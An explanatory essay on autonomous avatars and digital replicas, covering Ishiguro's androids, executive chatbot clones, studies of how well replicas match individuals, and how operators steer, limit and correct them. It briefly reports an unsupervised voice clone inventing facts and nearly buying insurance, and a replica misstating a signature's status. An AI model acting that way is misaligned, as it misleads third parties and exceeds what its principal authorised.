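# Autonomous Avatars: How Much to Delegate to a Digital Replica and How Far a Person Can Control It

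## What an autonomous avatar is and who controls it

An autonomous avatar is a digital figure or a robot that stands in for a particular person and does at least some things without that person steering it. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, uses one. He gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company communications, initially to help him with drafts. He liked the result enough to open it to his staff of more than 1,000, according to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), first published in The New York Times. Employees can now discuss a matter with the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they take it to Allaire himself. He built it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, and the article doesn't mention anyone checking its replies before employees read them.

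Allaire is the *principal*, the person the avatar represents. The *operator* is whoever steers or supervises the avatar at a given moment. There seems to be no operator while an employee chats with the bot. The employee is a *third party*, meaning anyone who deals with the avatar, such as a colleague, customer or child. An *avatar* is any digital figure or robot that stands in for a person, even if it neither looks nor thinks like them. Allaire's bot is also a *digital replica*, because it partly recreates a real person (his style and some of his judgement) and can act at least partly by itself.

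An avatar can be built by someone other than its principal, the person it replicates. At the storage company Wasabi, a colleague made a video avatar of the head of sales and showed him riding a horse in a cowboy costume. In *Be careful, Karen*, Reda Sadki describes building a copy of his mentor, the president of his foundation's board, and asking it a hard question about the foundation.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call such copies digital duplicates, which they define as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". A duplicate is partial because it copies only some of a person's attributes. It is at least semi-autonomous if it can do things without direct human control or intervention. Cognitive duplicates try to recreate how somebody thinks or writes, as a chatbot version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett did. Visual or auditory duplicates,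 such as the digital ABBA, recreate a face, a voice or a way of moving. A single duplicate can do both. The visual examples fit the definition somewhat loosely, since a hologram that repeats a fixed show has little autonomy.

A video-game avatar falls outside the definition because the player controls it completely, and this would be true even if it looked exactly like the player. An invented AI pop star is also excluded because, although it may perform by itself, it doesn't recreate a real person. Read strictly, the definition also excludes a robot that looks exactly like its owner but speaks only the words the owner supplies, which is how the best-known robot double began.

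### Androids and language models

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, presented a simple robotic avatar in 1999, a videoconferencing system on a mobile platform. Geminoid HI-1, a robot made to look like him, followed in 2006. *Geminoid*, by Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita, describes its silicone skin, made from a cast of Ishiguro's body, and the fifty pneumatic actuators beneath it. The robot cannot leave its chair. The operator watches two monitors and speaks into a microphone while an infrared system tracks the corners of the operator's lips and the robot's mouth copies their movement. The team chose remote control because the AI of the time could not keep up a long conversation.

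Two features of that machine are still important. People other than Ishiguro could operate the robot, even though it had his face. A server also produced blinking, breathing and other small movements automatically, so even this remote-controlled robot made some movements that no person controlled.

Start-ups sold robot avatars around 2010, but few employers then accepted remote work and the market faded until the pandemic, according to *Cybernetic Avatar* (Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana, 2025). By then, Japan's government had begun its Moonshot research programme, whose Goal 1 is a society free from the limitations of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050. Ishiguro manages one of its projects. The programme uses the term *cybernetic avatar*, but definitions vary. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) also uses it for technology that augments a person's own physical and cognitive abilities.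 In *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*, Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026) use it only for robots and digital figures that can perform tasks on their own while a human operator also controls or supervises them.

Researchers in this line of work turned to autonomy largely because they want one person to operate many avatars at once. In the slides *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society*, Ishiguro sets out the project's goal that by 2030 one person will be able to operate ten or more avatars on a task as fast and as accurately as a single avatar. Nobody can hold ten conversations at once, so the avatars must hold most of them alone. Ishiguro imagines a teacher in Hawaii with pupils all over the world, whose avatars handle about 80% of the talk and pass the difficult explanations to her. He calls the ideal *jizai*, roughly "free", meaning that the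 avatars act by themselves but always in line with what the operator intends.

Replicas that run on language models came from the other direction. By June 2025 executives were uploading their writings, speeches, interviews and even meetings to start-ups such as Delphi and Tavus, which turned them into chatbots and video avatars; Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) already warned that these could invent things. A replica of this kind talks without help from its first day, and what its owner has to add is the human check. The two lines are now joining. In Dubai, ATR's *The Ishiguro Project* includes work on a language model that lets one operator control several cybernetic avatars. (ATR is the Japanese research institute that houses Ishiguro's laboratories.)

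### Four arrangements

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts current scales by whether they measure the tasks a system performs, the system's role or the user's role. The user's role is the natural measure for a question about control, and it gives four arrangements.

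Under direct remote control, a person controls the avatar's actions in real time. The android Yui copies its operator's facial expressions, gaze, and movements of the head, upper body, arms and hands, while the operator sees and hears through the robot using a headset. Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* that two of these robots ran for about 1,131 hours at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

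A semi-autonomous avatar acts alone on some tasks, and a human supervises, corrects or takes over others. At the same Expo, mobile avatars guided visitors through a pavilion for all 184 days. ATR's summary of the trial, *サイバネティックアバターによる大阪・関西万博での長期実証実験*, shows one remote operator with two avatars and one with seven. In a design for conversation from the book by Ishiguro and colleagues, each avatar recognises speech and composes replies by itself. When it cannot handle a question, or the visitor's interest drops, the operator starts speaking, and software converts the operator's voice into the avatar's so that the visitor should not notice the change.

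An avatar that works autonomously under supervision carries out the whole task, while the human only watches and approves. Meta's personal agent Muse pursues a user's goals through connected applications and a web browser, but asks permission before it sends a message or buys something. Returning a decision to a human in this way is called *escalation*. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks such arrangements in four levels and places Muse, along with several similar products, partway from constant human involvement to occasional checks. Muse does not try to copy its user's personality, so it counts as an avatar only in the broad sense.

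An unsupervised avatar acts without anyone watching or approving what it does. The journalist Evan Ratliff connected an AI version of his voice to a telephone number and told it little more than that it was Evan. It then talked to call centres by itself, made up facts and came "pretty close to buying health insurance", as he told Radiolab (2024).

"Fully autonomous" can also describe a much more limited system that people have prepared in advance. In September 2024, robots at a public event in Osaka fetched objects for a person in bed without remote control or supervision. El Hafi, Onishi and colleagues (2025), in *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars*, explain that for reliability they had preloaded the user's posture and spoken instruction, recorded the objects' positions by hand and decided which robot would do what. The robots were not replicas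 of any particular person. An observer can infer little about how much a machine can handle from the absence of an operator, because people may have done some of the work beforehand.

An arrangement belongs to a task more than to a machine. When Allaire's bot helps with a draft, he can read the text before anyone else does; when it answers an employee, apparently no one reads the answer first. The borders are soft as well. Ishiguro and colleagues count five stages in how an operator can pass an intention to an avatar:

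1. The operator conveys voice and facial expression, and the avatar generates matching movements.
2. The operator conveys the voice alone, and the avatar estimates the emotion from it.
3. The operator gives only the main points, and the avatar composes the speech.
4. The operator gives an instruction, and the avatar produces the words.
5. The avatar observes the operator's behaviour, infers what the operator wants and acts on the inference.

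At some point in this series, the words are no longer the operator's own, and the book treats the question of whose intention is at work as unsolved. It is even harder for third parties to tell. When JST announced a trial with an android of Taro Kono, then Japan's digital minister, it warned that people may equate a close likeness with the person even when somebody else or an AI is operating it.

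### Steering, limits and correction

"Control" over an avatar can mean three things, which differ in when the human acts. *Setting limits* means deciding beforehand what the avatar may do without asking (its *delegated authority*), what it may never do, and which decisions it must hand back to a human. *Steering* means choosing or changing an action while it happens. *Correction* happens after the avatar acts, and includes stopping it, retracting or repairing what it did, and withdrawing its authority.

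Steering and limits fail for different reasons. Steering needs a human who is paying attention and a connection fast enough to carry the command. One operator with seven avatars cannot give each of them full attention. Limits depend on someone anticipating the situations an avatar will face. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a project manager's avatar may postpone an internal launch when engineers report a serious defect, but it may not change a promise to a customer, because that decision belongs to the sales team. This works if somebody thought of customer promises when drawing up the limits. Some limits hold whatever is said in a conversation. For example, an avatar with no means of payment cannot complete a purchase.

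A mistake can be corrected only if somebody notices it and the damage is repairable. Sadki's copy of his mentor told him that a document was still waiting for her signature. He knew it had been signed four weeks earlier, so the error did no harm. An employee who asks Allaire's bot about company policy may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer.

As an avatar gains autonomy, the main way of controlling it changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents in organisations, grades the autonomy that an organisation permits from "hands on" to "mind off". Towards the upper end, organisations replace supervision during the action with rules made in advance, and finally with delegated authority. According to the framework, actions also become harder to reverse and failures harder to contain. It predicts that most real applications will stay on the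 lower three of its five levels. If that is right, a person becomes less able to steer a more autonomous avatar or correct its actions, and has to rely mainly on limits in the situations that are hardest to foresee.

### Detachment, and the case of children

An avatar can become detached from its principal in two ways. *Detachment in conduct* means that the avatar acts against the principal's wishes or without their knowledge. The false statement about the signature, in the mentor's voice, is a mild instance. *Detachment in experience* means that the principal no longer feels the avatar's acts as their own. Ishiguro experienced something close to this with Geminoid HI-1. The robot was like a mirror to him when it sat still, but once it moved he could not recognise himself in it, although its movements were copies of his. Yet when visitors poked the robot's face while he was operating it,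 he strongly felt that he was being poked, although no touch signal reached him. The two kinds of detachment can therefore occur separately, and a principal may feel estranged from an avatar that does exactly as directed or well represented by one that is misinforming people.

All three kinds of control are harder to exercise when an avatar minds a child. A small child can get into danger in seconds, which leaves a remote operator little time to steer, and no list of limits will cover everything a child might try. Correction comes too late to prevent an injury, and a child may be unable to tell anyone what went wrong. Parents are nevertheless among the people the Moonshot programme aims to help, and Ishiguro's slides list the shortage of childcare places among the problems to solve. A parent at home with a child could work elsewhere through an avatar, which raises few of these difficulties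 because the avatar is not minding the child.

The carer's own presence may also be part of the care, and controlling an avatar cannot supply it. In an early case study, *Representing Personal Presence with a Teleoperated Android* (Nishio, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2007), Ishiguro talked with his ten-year-old daughter and a four-year-old boy who did not know him, sometimes in person and sometimes through his robot double. Nobody told the children who was controlling the robot. The daughter seemed to work out that her father was controlling it from elsewhere, but she still found it scary and preferred her real father, partly because the robot could not play with her or take hold of things. In his first task with the robot, the boy spoke only about 1% as much as it did, but by his second session he was talking nearly as freely as he did with Ishiguro in person. After meeting Ishiguro in person,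 he insisted that Ishiguro was a robot too. The study had only two children and a crude robot, so it proves little, but the researchers concluded that Ishiguro's presence had not fully come across even though he controlled everything the robot said.

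## How a digital replica is built and how closely it matches the person

Ishiguro's team could copy his face from a cast, but a person still had to supply the robot's words. To build a replica that generates its own words, developers start with a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fitting replies. The model can already hold a conversation, but developers still have to make it answer as a particular person would. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, note that how much of someone's psychology, values and style a replica reproduces depends on how developers train it.

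### Collecting the material

Most replicas begin with text the person has already produced, as Allaire's bot did. Private messages are a richer record of everyday speech than public writing. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12,151 conversations from about ten years of one volunteer's messages. An archive like this shows how someone talks to friends, but it contains little about decisions they made without writing to anyone.

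Researchers can also gather data for a replica by asking the person questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, starting with their life story. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset, contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Interviews and questionnaires capture opinions that may never come up in messages. But they rely on self-reports, and Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal people's stated values better than how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

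A replica built from recorded behaviour doesn't rely on the person's description of themselves. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), researchers tried to predict people's next actions from recorded computer use. In one example, the model correctly predicted that the user would alternate between a cricket video and a page of charts, but it got several of the clicks wrong. Such a record doesn't show why the person acted, so it may be of little help in predicting what they would do in a new situation.

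The easiest source to collect is a written description of what the person wants, but it omits whatever they don't think to mention. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had come to mind.

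### Turning records into replies

The simplest way to use the material is to put it in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, with an instruction to reply as this person. The model itself doesn't change, and the developer can correct errors fairly easily by editing the text. But ten years of messages are usually too much to include each time. With *retrieval*, software searches the archive for the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds only those to the prompt. The search may miss a relevant remark if it is worded in an unexpected way.

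*Fine-tuning* is further training on the person's text, which adjusts the model's weights until its replies resemble the person's. Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of additional weights, because full fine-tuning on the archive made their model much worse.

They then compared the methods on the same volunteer. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked real and simulated replies by how likely they were to be genuine. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval helped most with opinions and preferences. Asked about films, the fine-tuned version gave a short answer in the right tone ("mysteries and sci-fi"). The retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like a specific person. Combining the two methods worked best, beating retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. The underlying model was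 small, with about 7 billion weights, and the methods could compare differently on a larger one.

A memory system stores facts and events that the replica can update and consult later. Without one, the replica's information about its principal stops on the day the data was collected. That may be why the copy of Sadki's mentor was wrong about her signature. But more memory is not always better. When Guo and colleagues extended the history year by year, the replies became more like the volunteer's until the history reached back about eight years. Beyond that they became slightly less similar, perhaps because the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer had dropped.

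Wu and colleagues doubt that stored facts and preferences are enough for an agent that acts. The store is never complete, preferences depend on the situation, and people contradict themselves. Testing memory over years is also difficult without access to people's private lives. *CloneMem* (2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of AI clones, uses diaries, posts and messages that a language model wrote for invented people, so a clone that scores well on it may not do as well with a real person's archive.

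### Voice, face and tools

Copying a person's voice and face now takes less material than copying anything else about them. *CyberSelf* (2026), a virtual-reality system in which people talk with a double of themselves, needed on average about 20 seconds of video and 19 seconds of speech. *AI Twin* (2026), which describes a tool for practising English, found that a quick voice clone kept the speaker's timbre and general rhythm. The clone often kept the learner's accent too, and there were few ways to adjust it. A realistic voice and face do not improve the replica's judgement, and a convincing voice could even hide how little of the person the replica reproduces.

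The last step is to connect the avatar to tools such as email, a calendar, a browser or a payment method. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting system as a loop in which the avatar takes in what is happening, plans, chooses an action and carries it out through a tool, and the result becomes part of the next situation. Tools hold no information about the principal, but they make mistakes about the principal more serious, because a bad guess that would have produced an odd sentence in a chat can now lead to a purchase.

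### A formal definition of the goal

Wu and colleagues describe mathematically what all these parts would have to achieve together, in an appendix they call optional. The description is easiest to follow with one of their examples, in which the person the replica represents has a work trip that clashes with a parent–teacher meeting they promised weeks ago to attend.

They represent the identity of a person *u* as a pair:

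**Iᵤ = (zᵤ, Kᵤ)**

The first part, zᵤ, stands for fairly stable personality, such as values, decision style and attitude to risk. The second, Kᵤ, is a structured store of the person's knowledge and experience. In the example, the promise to the school belongs in Kᵤ and the tendency to put family promises before convenience belongs in zᵤ. Nobody can read zᵤ off directly, so the system has to infer it from behaviour:

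**zᵤ = f({(xₜ, oₜ)}), for t = 1 to T**

Here *t* counts moments up to the last one, *T*. The context at moment *t* is xₜ (the clash in the calendar), and oₜ is what the person did about it (say, took a later flight). The function *f* is whatever procedure infers the person's personality from a history of such pairs.

The avatar chooses its own action, aₜ, by a policy, π, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the context and the identity representation. The aim is to find the policy and the representation that best predict the person:

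**maximise E[log π(o | x, Iᵤ)], subject to C(π, Iᵤ) ≤ ε**

The expression π(o | x, Iᵤ) is the probability that the policy assigns to what the person did. E is the average over situations and responses drawn from Dᵤ, the distribution of that person's behaviour. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If the person took the later flight, the score is about −0.1 if the policy had assigned that choice a 90% probability, and about −4.6 if it had assigned 1%.

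C measures how inconsistent the avatar's identity is across tasks, and ε is the maximum inconsistency allowed. Without this limit, a system could fit each setting separately and be cautious with money in one application and reckless in another, even though nothing about its principal explains the difference.

A second condition concerns time, since the person and the avatar both change:

**D(Iᵤ, Ĩᵤ) ≤ δ at every time t**

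Wu and colleagues don't define Ĩᵤ explicitly, but from context it seems to be the person's actual identity, as opposed to the learned one. D is then the distance between the two, and δ is the largest distance allowed. On this reading, the replica may change a great deal as long as it changes along with its principal. The condition limits drift, the growing gap between what a replica does and what its principal wants.

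The paper proposes these conditions but does not test them, explain how to calculate C or D, or give values for ε or δ. The second condition has a deeper problem, because researchers can compare only behaviour and cannot directly observe a person's identity to check a model's version against it. The limit on inconsistency might also reduce accuracy. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time, so a replica that never changed its answers would differ from them in at least that respect.

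### A thousand Americans and their simulations

The usual test of fidelity is to withhold some of a person's answers, put the same questions to the replica and compare the two sets of answers. Park and colleagues did this for their 1,052 interviewees with questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In their first results, from 2024, simulations built from the interviews were 85% accurate, which became the best-known figure in the field. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is relative, meaning that the simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

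The team has since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports raw agreement:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

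The best simulation now scores about 92% on the relative scale (72.8 divided by 79.5). But giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of any individual, would score 75% on the same scale. A relative score therefore means little without that baseline.

The interview made predictions about ten percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, and a small part of it was enough for most of that gain. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%. Evidently a replica can predict opinions fairly well without information about how the person speaks. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study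 and collected the data before that.

### The average and the individual

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. In 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, the researchers put the same questions to 1,784 people from the *Twin-2K-500* sample and to each person's "digital twin", and compared 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 gets 0.833.

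Digital twins given all of a person's earlier answers scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. By this measure, using more than 500 answers per person barely improved the twins.

The full data did help somewhat in telling people apart. For each question, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers, which shows whether the twins of people who answered high also answered high, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. It averaged 0.20 with the full data, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal data. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-data twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of twins are one point off for each person,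 but the full-data twins get the order right.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why replicas can score well but still match individuals poorly. If a company had a replica of every employee and shuffled the replicas' answers to a question among the employees, the average and spread would stay the same, but nearly every answer would belong to the wrong person. To remove the part of the score that comes from knowing the average, the researchers subtracted each question's average answer and tested how well the models predicted each person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these deviations. In all four, using the average of the other participants' answers as the prediction for each person was more accurate than using the language model.

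People's answers can change, so some of the rest might be unpredictable. The *Twin-2K-500* participants had answered some questions twice, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in deviations is stable. Most of the stable part is specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz and dislikes cilantro more than most people do. The models recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answer to the same question. Fine-tuning on human answers made the models worse at recovering it in both cases that the researchers could compare, although in one case it brought the spread of answers closer to the human spread.

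The question-specific part was about 8.5 times as large as people's general tendency to answer high or low, which is a problem for the idea of a compact zᵤ. A good description of personality would contain more than that one tendency, but it would still have to generate many particular likes and dislikes. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found the same split in experiments, where twins could reproduce the average effect of a treatment but gave little information about who responded more or less than average.

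The newest results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their best simulations agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, given no information about any individual, 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found that twins were closer to the generic model than to their humans. A better model may explain part of the difference, although several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had not improved the match on the questions from the 19 studies.

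The choice of questions probably matters more. The best simulations in the interview study were given each person's other answers to the same attitude survey, while the digital twins in the 19 studies were often tested on unfamiliar subjects. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar pattern within one dataset. The question-specific differences that the model recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation in people's deviations on questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on questions outside that task. Testing a replica on familiar questions therefore gives a principal little reason to trust it on others.

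### Sounding like someone and deciding like them

A replica that writes in a person's style can fool people who don't know that person. Guo and colleagues also showed the replies to five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer. The strangers preferred the replies of one memory-based version to the volunteer's real ones, whereas the friends picked the real replies most often.

Friends can be unsure too, at least in a short chat. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a replica of one of their team from ten years of messages, using a prompt and retrieval. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two unnamed participants and tried to identify the real person. When the replica competed with a human friend imitating its principal, they chose the replica in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the principal, they chose the principal in 13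 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. The topics were imaginary emergencies, such as a baby elephant on the roof of a skyscraper, chosen so that the game would not depend on shared memories. The test did not measure whether the replica could predict the principal's decisions, such as whether she would accept a job.

Even within language, models copy some things better than others. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divided imitation into six abilities and found that models were best at matching vocabulary and keeping opinions consistent, and worst at matching tone and recalling the person's past. On a subset of multiple-choice questions about which reply a person had written, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, and the majority vote of human judges was right 66% of the time.

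*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) separated style from decisions most directly. It used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model given the customer's demographic profile wrote the next message in the customer's place. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the writer seemed to buying.

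The simulation matched customers who eventually paid almost exactly, but it was too willing when simulating those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the messages tested, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. They seemed to be weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of messages, compared with 40.1% in the simulation. Telling the model that it was free to lose interest reduced the average error but shifted much of it to the buyers. Chen attributes the pattern to training that rewards models for being helpful and engaged. The simulations were built from a thin profile and were not full replicas, so richer data might help. Still, a replica that is slow to refuse would be a serious problem for someone who usually turns salespeople down.

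### From answers to consequential acts

The evidence that replicas match people is weaker for decisions with something at stake than for survey answers. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real money, in which players decide things like how much to share with or entrust to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with both interview and survey data missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations with demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The two-hour interviews, which were so useful for predicting attitudes, did not improve predictions in the games. The simulations leaned too far towards the choice that earns the most money.

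Past choices of the same kind are a better guide. Ellis and Huang had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs. The participants also made the new choices themselves, and any of these decisions could determine a cash bonus. The agent matched 65% of their new choices with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions, and 74% with the 13 past choices. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the instructions. With the 13 past choices, the agent matched 99% of the easy decisions but only 69% of the hard ones.

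The participants could not tell which agent represented them better. Among those for whom the choice of agent made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than guessing. The stakes were small and the choices unusually clear-cut. Real delegated decisions involve more options and greater risk, so they may be harder to predict.

Giving a replica tools can make it match the person even less closely. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), researchers tuned simulated people's answers to match survey data, then gave them a travel-booking task. A simulated person's income affected the booking only weakly, and the model's strong default mostly determined it. These simulated people were typical members of a population, not copies of individuals, but a replica built on the same kind of model could inherit the same default.

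Even a replica with a small error rate is likely to make a mistake over many decisions. Suppose a replica agrees with its principal on 95% of decisions, compared with 74% in the lottery experiment, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one wrong decision in a series of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At 74% agreement, it would be 99.8%. Reducing this probability to 5% would require about 99.7% agreement.

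In practice, a replica's errors are unlikely to be independent. A replica that has misjudged a person's attitude to risk may get every investment decision wrong while handling every dinner invitation correctly. The person could then check 20 invitations, find no mistakes, and let the replica manage their savings.

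## How people and avatars share control moment by moment

An avatar that handles most situations correctly can still be useful if a person takes over the rest in time. In the *parallel conversations* of Ishiguro's Moonshot project, a few operators do this for a larger number of avatars. Most of these avatars are small robots or animated characters, not replicas of the operator, so timing and attention matter more than fidelity.

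Control passes back and forth between the avatar and its operator. The avatar senses what is happening, infers what the operator would want and acts alone. When it cannot continue, it asks the operator for help and hands over the conversation. The operator later hands it back. Delay, missing context or an inattentive operator can disrupt this cycle.

### Acting alone

In a shopping mall, an avatar's microphones pick up music and other people's conversations along with the visitor's voice. The software has to separate that voice from the noise without a prior recording of either. A visitor usually stands facing the avatar, so Ishiguro and colleagues have the software favour sound from that direction. In one of their recordings, the software captured all of the speaker's voice when it used this direction, but lost parts of it over about 30 seconds when it did not.

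The reply also has to come quickly. In human conversation, the next speaker starts on average within half a second. A dialogue system typically waits for about 0.4 seconds of silence before it treats the visitor's turn as finished and starts composing an answer. When the project's researchers described the problem, a language model on a remote server usually needed several more seconds. After about two seconds, visitors often speak again, and the late reply overlaps with what they are saying.

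The project's attentive listening system, which is meant for older people who need somebody to talk to, fills such gaps with responses that a laptop can produce immediately. If the speaker mentions having had a cake, it can say "um", repeat "Cake?" or ask what kind of cake it was. If nothing else fits, it uses a stock phrase such as "Really". These responses encourage people to keep talking. But because the system can use the stock phrase without understanding anything the speaker said, a smooth conversation is weak evidence that the avatar is following it.

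Inferring the operator's intention is easiest when the job has a definite goal, as in reception work, because developers can build the goal in beforehand. An open conversation has no such goal to check a reply against, which Ishiguro and colleagues give as an important reason for keeping a human operator available.

### Calling for help

An avatar can call for help only if its software detects a problem, and the software often fails to detect that it has misunderstood someone. Earlier semi-autonomous robots relied on a person watching them to spot problems, or on visitors saying set phrases such as "that is not right". Ishiguro and colleagues consider automatic detection still far from good enough for practical use.

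They distinguish four levels at which a spoken exchange can fail. Suppose a visitor asks an aquarium robot where the penguins are. At the *channel* level, the robot's camera misses her face and the conversation never starts. At the *signal* level, the robot mishears "penguins". At the *intention* level, it recognises every word but explains what penguins eat. At the *conversation* level, it interprets the question correctly but isn't designed to give directions. A detector that works only from the transcript would miss the channel failure, because there would be no transcript.

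Similar failures occurred in a month-long trial at Nifrel, a combined zoo and aquarium in Osaka. Six small robots guided visitors using the language model GPT-3, while two operators watched and took over when they saw a problem. About 90% of the interactions finished without a problem. Most problems arose because the system could not make sense of the situation, for example when a visitor spoke too quietly or the robot failed to detect a face. Few came from language or speech recognition. A newer language model would write better answers, but it would not by itself help the robot detect faces. The trial also provides little evidence about whether robots can call for help, since the operators decided when to step in.

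The attentive listening system does alert its operator when a visitor says little or when the system has produced few substantial replies. One operator managed three sessions this way, and users rated the system higher for understanding and empathy than they did without an operator. Silence is a crude signal, though, because a talkative visitor who was receiving wrong information might never trigger an alert. This would matter more in the sales and teaching systems that Mochizuki, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) built in *Construction and Evaluation of Sales and Educational Dialogue Systems in Parallel Conversations*, where a confident wrong answer could cost a customer money or mislead a pupil.

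### Handing over and handing back

An operator who joins a conversation partway through must first learn what has happened. The project's software condenses the conversation into short exchanges of two or three utterances that preserve who answered whom. In tests, these were about as readable and concise as ordinary prose summaries and conveyed the conversation more vividly. The Nifrel operators gave them fewer low ratings for usefulness than the raw speech-recognition text. However, GPT-3 wrote the summaries, so what the operator read about a problem in the conversation depended on the same kind of model that had the problem.

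While the visitor waits, an avatar can fill the silence as telephone clerks do. Ishiguro and colleagues draw on a study in which researchers held back flight information for about five seconds, and the clerks talked for roughly half of the delay. Repeating parts of the customer's request made up 21% of their utterances, sounds like "uhm" 19%, and asking the customer to wait only 6.3%. An avatar can use fillers for up to five seconds and recap the conversation for up to about ten. Longer waits need a new but related topic. The project's version has the avatar keep leading the conversation during this time, which makes a second breakdown less likely.

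A handover also needs a working network. JST's *Reliability-ensuring Cybernetic Avatar Infrastructure Allowing Interactive Teleoperation*, a separate Moonshot project, addresses delay, congestion and connection failures and aims to support more than ten avatars operating at once by 2028. The avatar can also handle the fastest reactions itself. According to JST's *Development of a CA which has a humanlike presence and a lifelikeness*, researchers gave robots proximity sensors so that the robots could grasp objects smoothly despite communication delays.

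Switching back to autonomous operation is technically simple if the operator and the dialogue software control the avatar through the same interface, as they do with the project's animated characters. Resuming the conversation is harder because the software needs a record of what the operator said. If the operator has just promised a visitor a refund, for example, the avatar may contradict that promise without such a record.

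### How many avatars one person can supervise

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the *fan-out*. The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They start from *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is roughly how long the operator must then spend on it. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", since much of the work is mental and hard to time.) One robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

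**Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Suppose an avatar can safely run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. It takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time, so one operator can handle five avatars, a fan-out of 60/15 + 1 = 5. After attending to the first avatar, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

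The "+ 1" stands for the avatar that the operator is attending to, and it should be included only if that avatar keeps working in the meantime. This is true in a conversation, where the operator speaks through the avatar. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) counts only active robots, so robots that stand idle while they receive instructions would give a fan-out of four in this example.

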